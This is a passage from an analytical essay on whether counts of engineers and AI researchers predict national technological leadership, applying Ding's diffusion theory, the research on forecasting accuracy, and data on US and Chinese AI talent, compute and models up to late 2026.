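His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which keep improving and have uses in almost every industry. A country gains little from such a technology until thousands of ordinary firms adopt it, which can take decades. Those firms need engineers who can adapt it to a mine, a bank or a food factory. A country with many such engineers therefore adopts the technology faster, its productivity grows faster, and it may eventually overtake richer rivals. According to Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal*, this means training many general electrical engineers instead of concentrating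 on top experts, and building strong links between universities and industry.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises the historical evidence in Ding's book. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because its many mechanical and civil engineers spread machinery from one trade to another. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries and grew faster. Ding also tests his theory on computers in a larger sample of countries.

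Ding argues that the Soviet Union looked stronger than it was because observers paid attention to its research and breakthroughs and not to how slowly its factories adopted new methods. For example, Soviet engineers were among the first to cast steel continuously on an industrial scale, in the 1950s. But by 1990 Soviet mills made less than a fifth of their steel that way, compared with more than nine-tenths in Japan.

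Japan is Ding's example of a challenger that led in prominent industries without overtaking the United States. Its companies dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but computers spread more slowly through the rest of its economy. He attributes this partly to weaker training in software. American universities graduated about 2,400 computer science students in 1971 and about 42,000 in 1986.

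Ding separated the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index that measure innovation from those that measure diffusion. On average, China ranked about 14th on the innovation indicators and 47th on the diffusion indicators. Someone who looked only at research spending, papers and patents would have thought China was more advanced than its ordinary firms were.

This is an argument for a talent indicator based on the number of competent engineers in the relevant technology and whether firms employ them, rather than on olympiad medals, Nobel Prizes or highly cited papers. Maloney and Valencia Caicedo found that American counties with more engineers in 1880 are richer today, which supports this argument. But the outcome in both cases is the wealth of a whole economy, which is different from making the best rocket or chip.

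Drezner, one of the reviewers, argues that the theory helps explain the past but is of limited use for forecasting, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers have begun to identify them early, for example by counting how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. That would help with a technology that is already spreading, but probably less with one that has just appeared.

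Wei and Solingen want Ding to specify beforehand which training systems work, so that he doesn't infer a good system from a good result. Ding concedes that he doesn't do this, and says that the form of training has changed from night lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees. This is a serious problem for forecasters, who would have to know which skills to count before the outcome was clear. An analyst in 1960 could easily have counted mechanical engineers and missed programmers.

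Kang explains Japan's case more simply, arguing that it had too few people to match the American economy. Ding answers that Japan's income per head peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%. The two figures must be measured differently, because Japan had about half as many people as America, and 85% of the income per head would give it only about 42% of the output. The 71% probably reflects the yen's very high exchange rate in the mid-1990s. Kang's explanation therefore seems stronger than Ding allows, at least for the size of Japan's economy, though it doesn't explain why computers spread slowly there.

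The Soviet Union is also a difficult case for a simple version of the theory. It trained more engineers than any other country, so it would have ranked first on a count of ordinary engineers. Ding can reasonably answer that these engineers had the wrong skills for computing and worked in factories with little incentive to adopt new methods. If so, the forecast depends as much on what firms gain from new technology as on how many engineers they can hire.

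### Warnings that change the outcome

A forecast can fail because people believed it. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Fear that Germany would build one first then led to the American project, and so helped the United States do it first. The warning was reasonable even though Germany never built a bomb.

This defence works only if the response to the forecast came before the forecast date and affected the thing predicted. American spending could change which country was ahead, but Germany abandoned its own attempt for other reasons, so Compton's date of 1943 was wrong regardless of what the United States did. Similarly, the United States could respond to the forecast of a missile gap by building more missiles, but that does not explain why the Soviet Union had so few in 1961.

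The American chip industry may meet that test. In 1987, as Pentagon advisers warned that Japan was taking the lead, 14 American companies formed a research consortium called Sematech. The government paid about half of its budget, or $100 million a year. American companies regained the largest share of world chip sales in 1993. But a 1996 study by Irwin and Klenow found that Sematech's members reduced their own research spending by about 9%, so the consortium may have done more to save them money than to increase research. South Korean competition, Japan's economic slump and demand for Intel's processors also helped American companies recover. The warning may therefore have helped reverse the trend it described, but probably only a little.

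Dismissing a technology can prompt someone to find a way to make it work. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone hoping to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An online essay, *Failures in technology forecasting*, argues that Rutherford's error is less surprising because his speech led directly to Szilard's idea. A reader objected that this shows how unpredictable technology is, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his remark to lead to a discovery. The objection seems right, because forecasters usually can't predict how people will react to their forecasts.

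It can also be sensible to act on a forecast that will probably turn out wrong. If American scientists had put the chance of a German bomb by 1944 at 10%, a crash programme would still have been worthwhile, and the lack of a German bomb would not have proved them wrong. Compton's warning is harder to defend as a forecast because he gave no probability.

### Recurrent alarms about scientist shortages

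Warnings also benefit the people who make them. In *Falling Behind?* (2014), the demographer Michael Teitelbaum describes five cycles of alarm, boom and bust in American science since the Second World War. Each began with claims that the country had too few scientists or was losing its lead. The government then spent more, and students entered the field. Training took years, so many of them finished after spending had levelled off, and they had trouble finding jobs.

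*Debunking Technical Competency as the Sole Source of Innovation* (Catledge, 2014) finds a similar pattern in American worries about the Soviet Union in the 1950s and Japan in the 1980s. Federal spending on research and development more than doubled between 1957 and 1967. After Sputnik, scientists pressed President Eisenhower to raise National Science Foundation grants for 1958 from $38 million to $55 million. In the 1990s, software and telecommunications companies claimed another shortage, but other sources did not confirm it.

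In the late 1980s, the National Science Foundation's policy office projected a shortfall of about 675,000 science and engineering graduates by 2006. This projection damaged the reputation of such warnings more than any other. The office knew that the number of 22-year-olds would fall, and it assumed that about the same share of them would earn these degrees. It called the difference between the projected number of graduates and the mid-1980s level a shortfall.

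If 5% of young people take such degrees, a fall in the age group from 4 million to 3 million cuts the number of graduates from 200,000 to 150,000. The method would count this as a shortfall of 50,000 a year, whether or not employers wanted those graduates. It also made no allowance for more students choosing science or more scientists coming from abroad. By the early 1990s, defence cuts and a recession had reduced demand, and a House of Representatives subcommittee reported an excess of new scientists and engineers. The foundation's director, Neal Lane, told Congress in 1995 that there had been no real basis for predicting a shortage.

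Catledge notes that the organisations warning of decline are often those that would gain most from federal money. This is a good reason to check their figures, but it doesn't make them wrong or insincere. Demand from politicians can also encourage weak assessments. Pennisi, in *Surveys Fail To Achieve Consensus On Global Technology Leadership*, reports that Congress gave a Pentagon specialist four months to choose about 20 critical technologies and rank the United States against other countries in each. Many observers thought such surveys produced dramatic headlines but mostly caused confusion.

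### How accurate are expert forecasters?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run the best-known tests of expert forecasts. In the project reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), 284 experts gave probabilities for political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that these experts struggled to do better than people from other fields, and often could not beat a simple projection from how frequently similar events had happened before. But the project did not find that experts were no better than chance, and it had almost no data on forecasts more than five years ahead.

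In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and carry out at least one nuclear test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists did better than the generalists on this question, but not on whether national borders would change. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives scores of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists on the 25-year nuclear forecasts. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

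These results are impressive for such a long period, and they concern a frontier technology. But few countries became declared nuclear powers after the forecasts, and some comparisons were easy. Tetlock and colleagues point out, for example, that Pakistan was obviously a greater risk than Iceland. They also had small samples and gave the forecasters little time. The specialists may have done well because they knew which governments had weapons programmes, not just which had physicists, but this can't be confirmed from the study.

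Intelligence analysts have done better over shorter periods. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. In 94% of cases, the analysts had given the actual outcome a probability above 50%. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's original project. The analysts were too cautious, whereas Tetlock's experts were overconfident.

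Mandel and Barnes scored each forecast as (f − o)², where f is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The analysts averaged 0.074. The published figures imply that about 40% or 60% of the events occurred, so the analysts' success did not come from predicting that rare events wouldn't happen. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

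The comparison with the missile gap is still limited. These analysts forecast no more than about a year ahead, often on questions such as whether a country would start a war within six months, whereas the missile analysts had to estimate secret production. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were unclear, though including them made the average score only slightly worse.

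Accuracy also depends on the forecaster. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. The same people tended to do well throughout, and they scored higher on reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Training in probability improved accuracy, as did working in teams. Two forecasters might therefore use the same statistics on graduates very differently.

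Tetlock and colleagues also give a formula that helps to explain why betting on the present leader works less well over long periods. If an event has the same independent chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

In the computing industry, two of five product leaders in 1990 had lost their position by 2010, or about 2.5% a year. At that rate, a leader has a 12% chance of being overtaken within five years and a 40% chance within twenty. Five products are too few to give a reliable rate, but the calculation shows why forecasting that current leaders will stay ahead can work very well over five years and still fail often over twenty.

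Long-range technology forecasts are harder to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were vague, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Most gave no probabilities, and few allowed a comparison with a simple baseline. Teller's forecast about the best scientists has all three problems.

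One review that Muehlhauser cites, *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), found that quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Expert judgement was better for predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were better for predicting when. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the study's comparison with random forecasts, so the differences between methods are more useful than its overall conclusion.

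Richard Albright reviewed the 100 technology predictions in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. According to Open Philanthropy, he asked eight experts from a range of scientific fields to judge them. The panel decided that just under half had come true on time. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright thought computing was easier to forecast because the cost and performance of its components had improved steadily for decades. Forecasters could extend this measured trend in the technology, but they could not have used it to predict which country would make the components.

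## What do talent indicators say about leadership in AI?

Since 2017, forecasters have repeatedly predicted that China will overtake the United States in AI, often citing China's large supply of scientists and engineers. Several of their deadlines have passed. The forecasters usually meant that China would have either the best-performing models or the widest use of AI, but they often didn't say which.

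### Forecasts that China would overtake the United States

*Beyond The AI Arms Race* (Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding) reports that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2017 that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and surpass it by 2025. In 2018 Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who had run Google's Chinese business, predicted that China would take the lead within five years (The Register, *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig*, 2018).

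Lee's forecast did not depend on elite scientists. His book *AI Superpowers* lists what a leading country needs: plentiful data, determined entrepreneurs, a supportive government, and scientists who are well trained but not necessarily world-class. The list omits computing power. At a book talk in Shanghai, Lee said the United States was at least ten years ahead in fundamental research but that this gave it little advantage, because academics publish their findings (Xing, 2018, *A tale of two tech giants*). That was reasonable in 2018, but large language models still needed a great deal of research, and American companies stopped publishing the details of their best ones. In 2023, at the end of Lee's five-year forecast, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of any Chinese model.

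Lee's forecasts were more accurate for particular uses of AI. He expected China to extend its lead in face and speech recognition, and to catch up in self-driving vehicles and drones. Chinese companies now dominate the markets for security cameras and small drones, and both countries have driverless taxis. None of his categories clearly covered large language models, much as forecasts about Japan in the 1980s omitted contract chipmaking.

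Allison and Schmidt (2020) warned in *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* that China might overtake the United States "in applying AI in the decade ahead". They based this partly on China's olympiad results and number of graduates, although olympiad rankings had been a poor guide to leadership in computing. The American lead in AI models does not refute their forecast, which is about the use of AI and runs until 2030. Even then, the forecast will be hard to score because they gave no probability and no measure of use.

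The most precise forecast was the doctorate projection mentioned earlier, which Zwetsloot and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made in 2021. They expected China to award about 77,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in 2025, and the United States about 40,000. China awarded over 50,000 in 2022, according to Voronoi's *China is Now Churning Out More PhD STEM Grads Than the U.S.* ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, calculated that Chinese output had grown by about 9% a year since 2000. At that rate, China would have awarded about 65,000 in 2025, below the projected 77,000.

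However, the figure for 2022 probably leaves out medicine, which the projection seems to include. China's education ministry counted about 82,300 new doctorates in all subjects that year. If four-fifths were in STEM, as in 2019, that was about 65,000, and growth of 6% a year would have been enough to reach 77,000. The projection may therefore have been close. But it was a projection of a talent indicator, so even if it were exactly right, it would not show that doctorates predict leadership in AI.

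| Forecast | Deadline | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 2017: China level, then ahead | 2020, then 2025 | Wrong on both dates for the best models |
| Lee, 2018: China slightly ahead | 2023 | Wrong for the best models, better for cameras and drones |
| Allison and Schmidt, 2020: China may overtake in applying AI | 2030 | Too early to score |
| Zwetsloot and colleagues, 2021: almost twice as many Chinese doctorates | 2025 | Right about the Chinese lead, perhaps right about its size |

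The simple baseline, that the United States would keep the best models, was right in 2020, 2023 and 2025.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The strongest public models are still American. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but the best of these are some months behind the strongest American models.

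Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI models differ. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found that Chinese models performed 6% worse in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (cited in ChinaTechNews.com, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. But in late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

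These estimates may be compatible, because a small difference in scores can take a long time to close. If the best American model scores 97% on a test and the best Chinese model 94%, the gap is about 3%, but American companies may have needed nine months to gain those last three points.

Comparisons of public models also leave out unreleased ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of data that Anthropic published in December, gives scores on the company's index of general capability. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November, and its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. That 6.9-point lead is larger than the 4.7-point gain from Fable 5 to the next version, Fable 5.1. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the true gap between American and Chinese models could be larger or smaller than the public one.

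China is stronger in some other areas. Gul reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes one of the most capable video generators. Gul also reports that models from the phone maker Xiaomi reached almost a fifth of the traffic within a year on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This figure overstates Xiaomi's share of all AI use, because many people and companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

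It can be unclear which country a model belongs to. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. A British researcher there counts towards Britain's talent, but most people would call the model American.

### Where top AI researchers come from and work

MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, created the best-known measure of elite AI talent. It sampled researchers whose papers had been accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and recorded where each had studied and where they worked at the time. It used the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to their country of origin.

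The table combines three studies that use this approach. The figures for 2019 and 2022 are from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). Those for 2025 are from City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* and the Carnegie Endowment's September 2026 study.

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
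| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 34% |

The share of researchers who took their first degrees in China rose mostly before 2022, but the share working in China kept rising as more graduates of Chinese universities stayed. According to City AM, nearly 70% of researchers with first degrees from China were still there in 2025, more than double the share in 2019. Nine of the ten universities that had taught the most authors as undergraduates were Chinese.

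These shares measure the very best researchers less reliably. NeurIPS accepted about 1,400 papers in 2019 and more than 5,000 in 2025, so having a paper there became less exclusive. The leading American companies also publish less about their best models, so some of their most important staff will not appear in a sample of authors. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, based on the 2022 conference, found that the United States was still by far the leading destination for roughly the top 2% of AI researchers.

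Counting AI researchers by country of origin would credit China with many people who work in the United States. In 2022, 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Where researchers work is a better indicator of which country will have the best models than where they come from.

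### Who stays and who returns

Sheehan and Zhuang checked whether the United States had kept its Chinese researchers. MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 people included 100 who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from about 79% to 92%.

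This happened despite visa delays, travel restrictions and criminal cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. But the study followed people who had already reached the United States, so it doesn't measure how many never came. If 13% leave every six years and nobody replaces them, a group of 100 still has about 76 members after twelve years. Because the stock shrinks so slowly, a forecaster who watched only the stock would notice a fall in arrivals very late, especially in a field where most people are young.

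One of the ten who returned was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi models are among the best open-weight models in the world. His return, like Morris Chang's move to Taiwan, adds only one person to migration statistics. Two other returnees took senior roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities, where they can train many more researchers.

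### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the past affiliations of the 223 people behind DeepSeek's first five papers. Only 24% had any ties to the United States, and 63% of those had spent just one year there. The 31 people who contributed to all five papers averaged more than 1,500 citations each, which contradicts the many reports that described the team as inexperienced.

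In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers, which added two newer papers.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Careers entirely in China, where known | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Median citations, 31 key authors | About 700 | 1,200 |

The 53.5% is 145 of the 271 authors whose affiliations the researchers could find. The share would be 65% if the other 85 had all worked only in China, and 41% if none had. The true share is probably closer to the higher figure, since people with no publication record are likely to be recent graduates of Chinese universities.

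Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes DeepSeek's team as entirely educated in China. The Hoover figures contradict this, because 80 authors had an American affiliation. Those authors also had more citations on average than the rest. Only ten of the 31 key authors had spent their whole careers in China, a much lower share than among all authors. Foreign experience may therefore have mattered most in the core team. The rise in citations is weak evidence of how good the team was beforehand, because other researchers began citing DeepSeek's papers after its success.

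Among the DeepSeek authors who had worked in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. Sheehan and Zhuang found that only 10% of Chinese researchers in the United States went back, but the figures differ mainly because the two studies sampled different groups. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers go to the United States and 100 return. A study of the original 1,000 will find that 10% returned, but a study of people who worked for a Chinese company will mostly include the 100 who returned. The DeepSeek data are therefore poor evidence that the United States is failing to keep researchers.

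They are better evidence that China can train researchers for a leading AI company at home. That was much less clear in 2018, when even Lee thought American research was ten years ahead. But DeepSeek is one company, and researchers studied it because it succeeded. A comparison with similar teams at less successful Chinese companies would better show how much training mattered.

### Do chips and money matter more than people?

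The main alternative to talent as an explanation for the American lead is computing power. The United States has better access to advanced chips and has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. It also has more capital. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested about $90 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres and equipment, while Alibaba announced plans that year to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years. A forecast based only on computing power would have correctly picked the United States.

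However, export controls cannot explain why the early forecasts failed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the restrictions began, so Chinese companies had been free to buy the same kind of chips. They had the people and many of the chips but had not yet committed to very large language models as OpenAI had.

The controls may explain more of the gap since then. Ahmed lists them among the main pressures on Chinese AI companies, along with immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). But Chinese models came closer to American ones in the year to June 2026, while the controls were in force. In June the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips, and Gul reports that the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter by the end of the month. The controls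 didn't stop China from building strong models, though China might have built the best ones without them.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on how the company's models had improved. The data show that compute for a single training run is a poor guide to how capable a model is. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

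Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

The largest Chinese companies could probably also carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 30,000 chips would take about three months. If better methods matter more than bigger runs, the people who invent the methods should matter a great deal, which seems to support using talent indicators to predict leadership.

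But researchers need compute to find out which methods work. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two combine:

progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

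The Carnegie study's figures for 2025 imply that about 20% more top researchers worked in China than in the United States. If American companies had five times as much compute for research as Chinese companies, a figure chosen for illustration, China's rate of progress would be 1.2^0.55 × 0.2^0.45, or about 54% of the American rate. To match the American rate, China would need about 3.7 times as many researchers as the United States. The exponents describe AI companies and may not hold for countries, which can copy each other's published methods. Still, the formula shows how a country could have the most researchers and stay behind for years.

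Compute and talent can also attract each other. Researchers prefer companies with enough chips to test their ideas, and investors fund companies with famous researchers. A talent indicator could therefore rise partly because a country is already acquiring more compute.

### Will headcounts matter less as AI does more research?

Using headcounts to predict leadership assumes that people do the research, which is becoming less true. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated the possible effect on research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the rest of their work is no faster, a standard economic formula implies that each person's total output is 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times what it was. Every economic model METR tried showed output more than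 doubling, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

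Tadepalli disputes that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a good reason to give them more compute, and some of the speed-up would come from that. Allowing for this brings AI's share below half. The objection shifts credit from AI to compute, so it doesn't restore the importance of headcounts.

AI assistance could change how countries compare even if no researchers move. Suppose China has 20% more researchers than the United States, but the best internal models double each American researcher's output, while the models available in China raise output by half. China's effective research workforce would be 10% smaller than the American one (1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8, against 2). A country's present lead in AI would then increase its research strength, which is another reason to expect the baseline to predict well.

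People also appear to remain hard to replace. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and the models fell well short. The best researchers may therefore become more valuable for a while, because AI can carry out far more of their ideas. A count of the very best researchers would then become more useful and a count of all researchers less so, though the very best are much harder to count.

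AI could also automate most research before the students counted in today's talent indicators start their careers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that AI could be leading research inside Anthropic by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The extrapolation extends a short trend, so the date could be wrong by years. But a 17-year-old who wins an olympiad medal in 2026 may not do independent research until about 2036. Even if Todd's date is five years too early, that student will start after AI has taken over most of the work.

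### Is China's talent base a leading indicator?

The best argument for using China's talent base as a leading indicator is that it grew before Chinese models became competitive. In 2019, 29% of the sampled NeurIPS authors had first degrees from China, but only 37% of those worked at Chinese institutions. By 2022 the share of sampled authors working in China had more than doubled, yet no Chinese company had a model that rivaled the best American ones. DeepSeek came close in early 2025. A forecaster who noticed the growing share in 2022 would have had two or three years' warning.

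The number of capable Chinese companies also fits this explanation. Gul lists more than a dozen with their own families of models. A country could produce one good model by concentrating its best people in a single laboratory, but this many companies must have drawn on a large pool of competent engineers, which is what one would look for under Ding's theory. Since more graduates now stay in China, American visa policy can do less to reduce that pool.

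The argument against talent indicators is that the same evidence predicted a Chinese lead that has not happened. Schmidt and Lee were right that China would become a serious competitor, but wrong about when it would overtake the United States. China's wealth, large internet companies and government ambitions also pointed to a strong AI industry, so it is hard to say how much the number of researchers added to the forecast. By 2025 more top researchers worked in China than in the United States, but the best public models were still American at the end of 2026. One year is too short to refute an indicator that may need five or ten, but it does show that having more researchers is not enough by itself.

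When the gap is only a few months, company decisions can also matter more than gradual changes in talent. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心. If other American companies did the same and Chinese ones did not, the gap could shrink noticeably even if no researchers changed jobs.

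China's talent base is much stronger evidence that China will stay close to the frontier than that it will lead. A forecaster who relies on the number of top researchers should expect the best public model to be Chinese by about 2030 to 2035, while one who relies on compute or on which country leads now should expect it to be American. The outcome will be a fair test of the two views only if people are still doing most of the research by then.
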